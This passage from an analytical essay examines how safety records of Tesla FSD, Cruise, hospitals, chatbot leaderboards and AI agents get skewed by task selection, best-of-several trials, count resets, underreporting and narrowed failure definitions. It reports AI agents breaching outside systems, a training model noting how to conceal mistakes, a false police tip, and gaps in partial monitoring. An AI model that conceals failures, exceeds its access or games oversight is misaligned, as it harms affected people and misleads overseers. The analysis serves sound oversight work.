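On all roads combined, cars using FSD had 61 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven cars. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, with its own collision rate on each type, the difference would have been 48 percent. Road mix therefore explains some of the gap, but most of it remains. Tesla's main comparisons avoid this problem by treating each type of road separately, but its figures also circulate in combined form. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD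 Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in roughly 4.4 billion miles on all roads, or one every 5.3 million miles.

A combined figure can also make a system look worse over time if its mix of driving gets harder. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 collision rates, that change alone would raise the overall rate by about 7 percent, even if FSD drove no differently on any given road. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the system is becoming less safe, but the harder mix would account for some of any worsening in the combined figures.

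Even when highway and street miles are counted separately, the miles within each group can differ in difficulty. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of Tesla's November 2025 safety report, the automated-vehicle safety specialist Koopman argues that drivers are more likely to use FSD on "easy miles". FSD reportedly switches off in sun glare, for example, which leaves the human to drive in conditions that are dangerous for anyone. Koopman also points out that a "highway" can be an interstate or a rural state road, and that fatality rates on the two can differ by a factor of five or more.

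Tesla concedes much of this in its European evidence, where it says it can't currently control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation across its fleet, and that these could affect when drivers turn FSD on. Koopman concludes that the November report is of no use in judging how safe FSD is in practice. The later breakdown by road is better evidence, and it would take a lot of hidden selection to explain a reduction of 40 to 69 percent on every type of road. But in Goodall's study a single variable removed three quarters of Autopilot's apparent advantage, so nobody can rule out from Tesla's data that selection explains the reduction.

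The comparison with ordinary drivers is weaker still. Government data don't split the national crash rate by road in a way that matches Tesla's categories, so Tesla estimates the split from the ratio of highway to non-highway collisions among its own manually driven cars. In calculating its "US average" for city streets, Tesla therefore assumes that this ratio is the same for all cars. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, instead calculated separate freeway and surface-street benchmarks from public crash and mileage data in four states. Waymo also has an interest in the result, but outsiders can repeat the calculation because the data are public.

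### Adjusting for difficulty

Recalculating a crash rate for a different mix of roads is a simple form of *risk adjustment*, or correcting results for the difficulty of the work. New York's surgical report cards used a more detailed version. Analysts used past cases to estimate each patient's probability of death, given characteristics such as age and other illnesses. They added up these probabilities to get an expected number of deaths and compared it with the actual number.

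The server company could do the same. At the failure rates above, an agent that does 475 easy jobs and 25 hard ones should fail about 1.7 times, and one that does 250 of each should fail about 12.8 times. An agent with two failures on the first mix and an agent with 13 on the second are both close to average for their mix of jobs, although the first would pass the rule easily and the second would fail it badly.

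New York's surgeons selected healthier patients even though the state published risk-adjusted figures. Dranove and colleagues give several reasons why adjustment doesn't remove the incentive. One is that surgeons know things about their patients that aren't in the database, and an analyst can't adjust for those. For instance, two patients may both have diabetes in their records when one has a far more severe case. An engineer assigning jobs to an AI agent can likewise know more than is in the log. Suppose that half of the hard tasks are migrations of tidy databases, which the agent fails 2 percent of the time, and half are migrations of messy ones, which it fails 8 percent of the time. If the log labels them all "hard", the expected failure rate is 5 percent. An engineer who gives the agent only the tidy ones makes its failure rate 60 percent lower than expected.

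Selection can hide poor quality even when the adjustment is accurate. Good and bad surgeons may get similar results with fairly healthy patients and differ mainly with very sick ones, so a bad surgeon who avoids the very sick is hard to tell from a good one. Similarly, if every agent on the market can reset passwords, no formula can determine from a record of password resets which agent can migrate a database.

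Another reason to avoid hard cases is that their results vary more by chance. A few unlucky deaths among very sick patients can put a surgeon at the bottom of a published ranking. Surgeons who fear this more than they value an equally lucky run will avoid risky patients, even if the adjustment for patients' risk is fair on average. A threshold rule makes this worse, since a single failure can decide whether a record meets the threshold.

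People can also manipulate the difficulty ratings. If the team labels 100 of its easy jobs as hard, it adds 4.9 to the expected number of failures. In the example with 475 easy jobs, an agent with six failures would then look slightly better than expected, even though it had failed more than three times as often as correct ratings would predict. The adjustment therefore depends on the honesty of the person who rates the jobs. It helps if somebody outside the team rates each job before the agent starts, and assigning jobs at random would prevent the team from choosing them.

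### When the easy tasks come first

One defense of records built on easy tasks is that starting with such tasks is good practice. A new agent shouldn't begin with the payment database, and the healthcare IT team in the Cloud Security Alliance's example was surely right to start its agent on reading and summarizing data.

That defense holds as long as the autonomy covers the same work as the record. If the agent has reset 475 passwords with almost no failures, the company has good reason to stop reviewing its password resets but very little reason to stop reviewing its database migrations. An agent that fails on 5 percent of migrations still has a 28 percent chance of completing 25 without a failure. The team that kept step-by-step review for changes to its login code after months of smooth routine updates was applying this distinction.

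In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue, using automated driving as their example, that a reported failure rate depends on the developer's choice of vehicles, routes and testing strategies as well as on how well the system drives. They say that any claim based on the data should include the conditions the data covers. A company should say that its car has a certain failure rate on particular roads in particular weather, and it needs further evidence before claiming anything about other roads.

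A company can apply this to its agents by keeping a separate record for each type of task and granting autonomy one type at a time. This is slower because each type needs enough jobs to build a record. Somebody must also decide what counts as a type, and a team that wants faster promotion will prefer broad types, such as "database work", which could include both reading a table and deleting one. If an agent earned its record by declining the difficult jobs, it must keep declining them after promotion, or the record no longer covers the work it does.

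Tesla's European application has a gap of this kind. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary customers in North America, whereas in Europe, Tesla's own engineering drivers had driven about 793,000 miles with FSD. The company tries to close the gap with more than 230,000 tests of particular situations, such as roundabouts and crosswalks, on fixed routes in six European cities. It also reports that FSD in North America has lower collision rates than manually driven Teslas in Europe on every type of road, though some of the differences are not statistically significant. This evidence is relevant, but regulators still have to judge how well it applies to ordinary customers using FSD on European streets.

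### Publishing the best of several trials

A team can also select after the work is finished, by running several trials and submitting the best one. The agent that fails on 0.5 percent of its tasks has about a 12.5 percent chance of staying within two failures in 1,000 when the team reports everything. If the team runs ten copies of it, each on its own set of 1,000 tasks, the chance that at least one passes is

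1 − (1 − 0.125)^10 ≈ 74%

The team then submits the log that passed and doesn't mention the other nine.

AI companies have done something similar with a public ranking of chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies tested many versions of their models in private and published a score only for the version they chose to release. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

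A model's score reflects both its quality and some luck in which users and prompts it gets. The highest of several scores is likely to reflect good luck, so on average it overstates how good the model is. To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four models from other developers scored between them, so whether the model ranked above or below those four would depend on which score was published. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

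LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It also notes, correctly, that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the higher of two scores gains from that random variation.

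LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much a company gains from private testing, and LMArena points out that the answer depends on how much the simulated versions vary in quality, which the researchers chose. The paper is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as users keep voting on the released model. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes.

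Both sides have a stake in the argument, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. An earlier reply from the operators disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who has no model in the ranking. Willison felt they had skipped the most interesting point, that companies could submit dozens of models, publish the best score and quietly withdraw the rest.

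If a team tries ten configurations of its agent and some really are more reliable, it is reasonable for the company to choose the best one. The mistake is to use the same results both to choose the agent and to certify it. On Chatbot Arena, new votes correct that mistake because people go on comparing the model with others after its release. A threshold rule has no such correction, since passing it ends the reviews that would have exposed a lucky result. The company can correct the mistake itself by testing the chosen agent on a fresh set of 1,000 tasks before promoting it. If the ten copies were identical, the winner's chance of passing falls back to 12.5 percent. For the leaderboard, Singh and colleagues recommend a stricter remedy: permanently publishing every result, including those from private tests.

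### Restarting the count after an update

A team with only one agent can get several trials by running them one after another. Suppose the company lets the team restart the count after any update to the agent's software, and after every third failure the team releases a trivial update that doesn't improve the agent. Each attempt has a 12.5 percent chance of passing, so the team needs eight attempts on average, or about 4,500 tasks. By the time the agent passes, the team has dropped about 21 failures from the count.

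A rule that counts only the latest 1,000 tasks has a similar weakness even without updates, because an unreliable agent will eventually have a lucky stretch. Weber and Taneja's scheme, which is based on an agent's recent outputs, partly guards against this by withdrawing autonomy if corrections increase again. This works only if someone keeps checking the outputs after the promotion.

It makes sense to restart a count after an update that could change how safely a system performs. On the busier town streets, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43 percent between 2024 and 2025, a period in which Tesla released a major new version, so failures from early 2024 would be a poor guide to how the system drives now. A restart also keeps a few early failures from ruling an agent out for good.

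An update can introduce new faults as well as fix old ones, so it makes past successes out of date as well as past failures. If an update is big enough to erase the agent's failures, it should also erase its successes and any autonomy they earned it, and the agent should go back under review until it passes again. Teams would then gain less from restarting a count to get rid of failures after a promotion, but they would be tempted to describe major updates as minor so that their agents could keep working without review. Somebody outside the team therefore needs to decide which updates restart the count, preferably before anyone knows how many failures the old version had.

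## Leaving failures out of the record

Restarting a count removes failures already logged, but many failures are never logged. Sometimes the person who saw the failure doesn't write it down, and sometimes an organization that knows about it keeps it from the regulator or manager who decides how much autonomy the system gets.

### Why front-line staff stay silent

People who report a failure suffer for it immediately, often by being blamed, while the benefits come later and go mostly to others. At the server company, the engineer who discovers that the agent broke a database may have approved the agent's plan, so reporting the failure would mean admitting their own mistake.

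With a team bonus, logging a failure can cost an engineer's colleagues money too. Suppose the company pays each of ten engineers $1,000 for every quarter in which the log shows no more than two failures. An engineer who logs a third failure loses $1,000 and costs the other nine a total of $9,000, and they will probably know who logged it.

*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined rewards like this in factories. It opens with the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

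GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of manufacturing sites and estimated that 22 percent of manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries. About 69 percent disciplined workers for unsafe behavior, and 56 percent tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident. Customers may add to the pressure for low rates. Among manufacturers doing contract work, 38 percent of those whose customers had asked for their injury rates rewarded workers for low rates, compared with 13 percent of the others.

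Several experts told GAO they thought that rewards for low injury counts discourage reporting, especially when an injury is easy to hide, the reward is large or a whole team stands to lose it. The research GAO found doesn't confirm this. Only two of the 26 studies tested whether incentive programs change how often workers report injuries, and both found no effect. Only one of the two looked at rewards for low injury counts, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people at their workplaces reported injuries. Some experts told GAO that the question is hard to settle because, without access to medical records, researchers can't identify workers who were hurt but didn't report it.

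Anonymous surveys are one way to find failures left out of the record. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013), in *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, surveyed 1,020 apprentices at three union training programs in and around St. Louis and Chicago. Fewer than half said workers at their current site reported injuries always or most of the time, and 31 percent said workers rarely or never did. Of the apprentices who had been injured at work, 77 percent had told an employer or supervisor about at least one injury, which suggests that nearly a quarter had reported none.

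At sites that disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24 percent of apprentices said that people usually reported injuries, compared with 48 percent elsewhere. Only 30 percent of apprentices at those sites felt they could report an injury without worrying about their job, compared with 66 percent elsewhere.

By contrast, apprentices at sites that rewarded individuals or crews for low injury counts were about a quarter more likely to say that people usually reported injuries. Rewards for supervisors made no difference. Employers that pay bonuses may also have organized safety programs, since the same sites often had safety coaching. The survey also measured what apprentices believed about their coworkers, and apprentices on a site where everyone hides injuries may think there is little to report. One apprentice described a crew's reasoning as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at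 100 days", while another thought prizes made people work more safely.

A smaller survey of 135 plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters, described in ENR's *Construction Injuries Still Are Under-Reported*, found that 27 percent had left at least one of their own injuries unreported. Most of that group considered their injuries too small to mention, but workers also cited fear of losing a safety reward. These studies are stronger evidence against punishing people for what they report than against paying teams for a clean log. The case against bonuses rests mainly on expert opinion and on reasoning about who stands to lose what.

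Fear is only one reason people don't report failures. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), by a management consultant, cites research by Ethan Burris of the University of Texas that distinguishes fear from futility, the belief that speaking up is safe but changes nothing. An engineer who has logged five faults and seen none fixed has little reason to spend twenty minutes logging a sixth.

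### Hospital reports compared with patients' charts

Hospitals offer the best measurements of how much staff leave out of incident reports, because a patient's chart is a second record of the same events. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) compared charts with incident reports in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

Reviewers took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, who were discharged from hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the charts for signs of harm from medical care. Physicians then reviewed the 420 flagged cases and found 302 harm events, ranging from temporary injuries that needed treatment to deaths. The inspector general described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it.

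HHS OIG repeated the exercise for patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The 2018 percentages shown without counts in the table are national estimates.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found in charts | 302 | 299 |
| Events the hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
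| Systems that counted as capturing an event | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Missed | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

The inspector general says the fall from 86 to 49 percent suggests a big improvement. The fall doesn't show that nurses and doctors report more than they used to, because the later study also gave hospitals credit for events that other kinds of surveillance had caught. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals most often caught events by reviewing medical records or by monitoring patients in real time. The figures suggest that a hospital finds more failures when it doesn't wait for somebody to report them.

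Severity made little difference to whether staff reported an event. In the first study, staff had reported only two of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death, and the second also found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than those that caused temporary harm. A rule that counts only serious failures, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's requirement of eight weeks without a critical incident, may therefore still miss many of them.

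An event's visibility had more effect on whether staff reported it. Staff had reported every patient fall in the 2008 sample but only one of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at one moment in front of witnesses, while an infection develops over days and can look like part of the patient's illness. Similarly, engineers will probably log the failure if an agent takes down a website at noon. If the agent corrupts a few records a day, the damage may go unnoticed for so long that nobody connects it to the agent.

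Most of the reports seem to be missing because of how staff understood harm. In the first study, administrators said staff probably had not considered 62 percent of the events reportable, often because there was no obvious error or the harm was a known side effect. Another 25 percent were of a type that staff usually reported but hadn't in this case. Administrators attributed these omissions to lack of time and to staff assuming a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported this 25 percent, the capture rate would have risen from 14 to 38 percent.

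The second study found much the same. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that staff didn't regard 46 percent of the missed events as harm and found another 20 percent hard to distinguish from the underlying disease. Staff agreed that they should have captured just 8 percent. The hospitals gave these explanations themselves and had reason to prefer innocent ones, but neither study establishes deliberate concealment.

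The hospitals made few changes in response to the reports they received, which would not have encouraged more reporting. In the first study, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. In the second, they investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information, and made improvements after 11.

Hospitals also don't always report the events they capture. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but hospitals had reported five. Two of the events that hospitals failed to report to their state had contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals had misread the criteria, and others couldn't say whether they had filed a report.

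Neither study describes any promise of lighter inspection for hospitals with few incident reports, so this underreporting happened without the incentive that a threshold rule creates. It is large enough to defeat such a rule on its own. If the server company's engineers logged failures at the rate hospital staff did in 2008, then under the original rule of five failures in 500 jobs, the agent could fail about 36 times, or on 7 percent of its jobs, before an average of five failures were logged. At the 2018 rate, it could fail 14 times.

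Uneven reporting also makes comparisons between teams misleading. If two agents fail equally often, but one team logs 80 percent of its agent's failures and the other logs 20 percent, the first agent appears to fail four times as often. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed for the first study said their own reporting data were hard to interpret for a related reason. More reports of an event could mean that it had become more common or that staff had got better at reporting it.

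### What Cruise told regulators about a crash

When an organization knows about a failure that is missing from the official record, it may have learned of the failure late, known about it for months before reporting it, or decided to hide it. These cases can look identical from outside, but better monitoring helps only when the organization learned late, and only the decision to hide the failure is fraud.

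Investigators have established that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, deliberately omitted information about a crash. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a person driving a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024).

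The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated Cruise's response for the boards of Cruise and General Motors. It examined about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The programmer Dan Luu's detailed notes on the firm's report trace what Cruise knew hour by hour.

Cruise blamed the Nissan in a press release issued at 12:53 a.m. on October 3 and didn't mention the dragging, which employees said they didn't know about yet. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in the company's chat that the car had driven on after the collision, and at 6:00 a.m. more than 100 people attended a crisis meeting where the dragging was discussed. A 45-second video showing all of the dragging was posted in the chat at 6:28. Shortly afterwards, the chief executive and the head of communications discussed whether to give journalists the full video or correct the press release, and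 decided to do neither.

Cruise then spent the day briefing officials. In the table below, NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator.

| Time on October 3 | Audience | What Cruise showed or sent | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | San Francisco mayor's transport adviser | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
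| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Full video, which froze or went black at key moments | Nothing |
| 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol | Full video with connection problems, by Cruise's account; only part of it, by the department's | Nothing |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Upload of the full video | – |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | Written report due within one day | Nothing |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Full video several times, without problems | Nothing until officials saw it and asked |

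Cruise says its staff meant to disclose the dragging by playing the full video without describing it. They expected officials to ask about what they saw, but poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing it. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence supports this account of the playback, although it interviewed no regulators. Federal prosecutors also accept that technical difficulties kept the dragging from being shown at the NHTSA meeting. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it saw only part of the video and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's and the department's accounts could both be true if the connection failed during the part that showed the dragging.

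Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, which bad internet can't explain. The form asked for a description of events before, during and after the crash. A second report, due after ten days, left out the dragging again. Quinn Emanuel found that a paralegal had filed it after checking for updates, and that nobody had told the paralegal to add anything. Cruise first included the dragging in its 30-day report on November 2, after Forbes had published the story and California had acted.

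The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years.

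The admission goes further than the findings of Quinn Emanuel, which blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Luu argues that conduct the report calls unconscionable is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. Luu may be right, but that would be a reason to worry about the records other technology companies keep.

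Cruise's driverless permit was at stake, and the company's business depended on it. On the afternoon of October 3, its chief executive and chief operating officer rejected the idea of grounding the fleet, which safety and engineering staff had raised. Leaving the dragging out of the report did not change Cruise's crash count, because Cruise still reported the crash. But it made the incident look like only a collision caused by a human driver, when the Cruise car had also failed to notice a person trapped beneath it and driven off.

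The earlier cost-benefit model doesn't explain this case well, because discovery was almost certain. Cruise had uploaded the full video to NHTSA about an hour before it filed the false report, and city officials watched it that same afternoon. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the accident. A regulator that relies on penalties alone assumes that people in a crisis will work out their chances of being caught.

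### Tesla's late crash reports

The evidence about Tesla is much less conclusive. A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems, some within one day of learning about them and others within five. NHTSA (2025) wrote to Tesla on September 25, 2025, as part of an audit of how well the company complies. The agency had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, and it attached a list of more than 120 potentially late reports.

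Tesla attributes the delays to a fault in its data collection. The letter offers some support for this, citing preliminary information that communication problems in the vehicles may have affected when Tesla heard about at least some of the crashes. Tesla had named an internal review of its data as the source for some reports, which would fit with it discovering old crashes in its own files. NHTSA asked who at Tesla first learned of each crash and when, and requested a history of every relevant system outage since August 2021.

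More seriously, the agency had also received information alleging that customers had told Tesla about crashes with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving engaged, and that Tesla might never have reported them. The letter asked for a list of any such crashes. Tesla had until November 6, 2025 to reply and faced penalties of up to about $139 million if it failed to answer properly.

Tesla did file many reports long after the crashes, but the letter makes no finding on whether the company broke the order, left out crashes or concealed anything. The deadlines run from the day a company learns of a crash, so a report filed months after the crash can still be on time. This is fair to a company whose equipment failed, but it also lets a company gain time by learning of crashes slowly.

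Delays in logging can distort a record even if engineers eventually enter every failure. The server agent should fail about five times in 1,000 tasks, and under one rule it passes with at most two failures. If the tasks take ten weeks and engineers enter each failure two weeks after it happens, the log on the last day covers only the first eight weeks and contains four failures on average. This raises the agent's chance of passing from 12 to 24 percent. A four-week delay raises it to 42 percent. If the agent passes, the company ends the reviews before engineers enter the remaining failures.

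No permit depended directly on the reports in the audit, which NHTSA uses mainly to look for defects. But Tesla relies on collision rates in its application for European approval of Full Self-Driving. The letter doesn't cover those rates. If the same communication fault kept crashes out of the data behind them, the rates would be too low, so European regulators have reason to ask whether it did.

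### AI laboratories in 2026

AI developers have more control over their safety records than carmakers do, because a car crash usually leaves a damaged car, a police report or a witness. When an agent misbehaves inside a company's own computers, the only trace may be a log that the company keeps. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, studied 18 incidents, drawn mostly from developers' disclosures and from government and independent investigations. They apply the term "dark figure", which criminologists use for crime missing from official statistics, to AI.

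Some failures go unrecorded because monitoring is partial. In two of the cases OpenAI disclosed, its monitors had covered only 20 percent of the samples in the training runs. In one of these, a model in training had been writing notes to itself about concealing mistakes, and the monitor caught the behavior after six weeks. When Anthropic first searched its transcripts for cases where its models had reached real systems during security exercises, it missed one of four incidents. Its monitoring also doesn't cover all internal use of its models.

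How much a 20 percent monitor misses depends on how often a behavior recurs. If the monitor picks samples at random and recognizes the behavior whenever it sees it, the chance of catching something that happens n times is

1 − 0.8^n

Monitoring a random fifth of tasks gives a 20 percent chance of catching a type of failure that occurs once, 67 percent if it occurs in five tasks and 89 percent if it occurs in ten. Such a monitor will probably catch a habitual failure, but it will probably miss a single one, even if it is serious. Using the raw count in a threshold rule is also dangerous. If the server company monitored a random fifth of the agent's tasks, the agent would pass the two-failure rule as often as if the team had hidden four fifths of its failures. A company that knows its coverage can correct for this by multiplying the count by five, but an outsider can do so only if the company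 publishes the coverage.

A company can also fail to respond adequately after its staff notice a problem. In July 2026, during an evaluation, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20 and promptly said so publicly the next day. But an OpenAI team had seen problematic behavior as early as late May, and its warning hadn't led to an adequate response. OpenAI had also run the evaluation without a monitor that, by its own estimate, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

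For other incidents the delay was longer. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI knew about the breach in June and waited, or found it months later while searching its logs.

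The second explanation is plausible, because OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' petabytes of activity logs will take months. It has also been notifying dozens of outside organizations. A long review can delay disclosure without anyone intending it to, but a company that lets agents act faster than it can check their logs has chosen to learn about some failures late.

Anthropic had a similar delay on a smaller scale. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026). That delay includes both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police, which deserve different responses.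 Anthropic was late, but this does not establish that it concealed the incident.

Lemieux and Abouzeid call the gaps they list known undercounts, a milder charge than concealment. They worry mainly that the organization operating an agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. Anthropic's account of its security exercises shows how the labels can change. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief. To its credit, Anthropic corrected its interpretation in public, but for six weeks the only official explanation was the one more favorable to its models.

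Records that developers don't control have already provided information missing from the developers' own disclosures. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public records from a website-scanning service to find that agents were probing data providers for weaknesses as early as March, two months before any incident the developers had disclosed. The UK's AI Security Institute counted total runs as well as failures in its own tests, and reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's published cases can't be used to calculate a rate like that, and the company warns against reading them as a measure of how often its models misbehave.

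None of these laboratory incidents involved a formal rule granting an agent more autonomy for a clean record. Most happened during training, testing or internal use, where the developer decides how much freedom its agents have. Reporting an incident can still reduce that freedom. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) announced that the company had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

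## Changing what counts as a failure

Even if engineers log every failure, the count depends on the definition of a failure. A definition usually has a severity cutoff, which sets how bad an event must be, and a time window, which sets how long after the system stops working an event can still count against it. It also needs a rule for assigning cause, and it may exclude groups of events, such as those during planned maintenance.

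Someone who wants to lower an AI system's failure count can reclassify events one at a time, but this usually means writing something false or debatable about each one. Changing the definition of a failure removes all the affected events from the count at once, and every log entry can still be accurate.

### One hundred events under two definitions

Suppose the server agent completes 10,000 jobs in a year, and the log lists 100 events in which something went wrong during or after a job. The company's stricter threshold rule, two failures per 1,000 jobs, allows 20 failures. The table applies a broad and a narrow definition of failure to the same 100 events, one part at a time.

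| Part of the definition | Broad version | Events left | Narrow version | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity cutoff | An engineer had to repair something | 90 | Customers lost service for at least ten minutes | 40 |
| Time window | Began during the job or within 24 hours of it | 85 | Began during the job or within five minutes of it | 28 |
| Cause | The agent contributed | 80 | The agent was the only cause | 14 |
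| Exclusions | None | 80 | Planned maintenance | 10 |

The agent has four times the allowed number of failures under the broad definition and half the allowed number under the narrow one. Each narrow version is easy to defend, because customers care about outages, a short window avoids blaming the agent for unrelated faults, and nobody expects full service during maintenance. The rule about cause finally brings the agent under the limit. Amazon applied the same rule when it called its 13-hour outage "user error, not AI error".

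A company can also make its agent look good by defining failure more narrowly for the agent than for whatever it compares the agent with. For example, human engineers might have the same 100 events in the same number of jobs. If the company counted the engineers' failures broadly and the agent's narrowly, the agent would appear eight times as safe.

### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla's comparison of its driver-assistance systems with ordinary US drivers has a mismatch of this kind. Reuters (2026) examined the company's method and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review it. Tesla counts crashes of its own cars only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but for the national average it used federal data on crashes in which a tow truck removed a vehicle. Many crashes that require a tow are too mild to set off an airbag, so the national count includes crashes that Tesla would leave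 out of its own.

For much of 2025, Tesla's leaders said that its technology was ten times safer than human drivers. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician at the safety regulator NHTSA, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Teslas and the average car. He found that Teslas using the driver-assistance systems went about three times as far between crashes, and two other researchers checked the calculation. Benedetti doesn't conclude that the technology is three times safer, because the comparison has other flaws, such as the difference in vehicle age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have better safety features.

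In November 2025 Tesla stopped including its simpler Autopilot system in the figures and changed its claim for Full Self-Driving (FSD) to seven times fewer major collisions. Reuters found that it was still using the towed-vehicle baseline in May 2026. If the same threefold correction applies, the figure drops to a little over two times. By November 2026 the claim had risen to nine times, according to Motorhead.

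Tesla bases its national average on a federal database that samples crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, because it considers these the closest in severity to the crashes it counts itself. It compared this database with two other federal ones, one covering only fatal crashes and the other covering police-reported crashes of every severity. About 72 percent of the police-reported crashes in 2023 only damaged property. Tesla concedes that differences between the data sources may raise or lower the national average.

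That is a reasonable argument for choosing the third database, but it doesn't explain why Tesla used the total from it, since the same federal data identify the crashes in which airbags deployed, according to Reuters. The senators who later took up the matter suggest that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure on purpose. The available evidence doesn't settle whether it did, and Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions.

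Tesla's claim that the most direct comparison is between Teslas using FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves is more defensible, because both groups then have the same severity cutoff. In that comparison, FSD's 61 percent reduction in major collisions is a factor of about two and a half, far below seven, even before adjusting for road type. The main collision evidence in Tesla's European application uses this comparison, although Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, says that Tesla also gave European regulators the inflated figures.

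Waymo avoids the mismatch by counting a given type of crash, such as those with airbag deployments, the same way for its own cars and for human drivers in the same cities.

These figures could affect how closely people watch the system. In November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would "look closely at the safety statistics" and expected to let drivers text at the wheel within a month or two. As of late May 2026, Tesla had not allowed texting.

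### Five seconds or thirty

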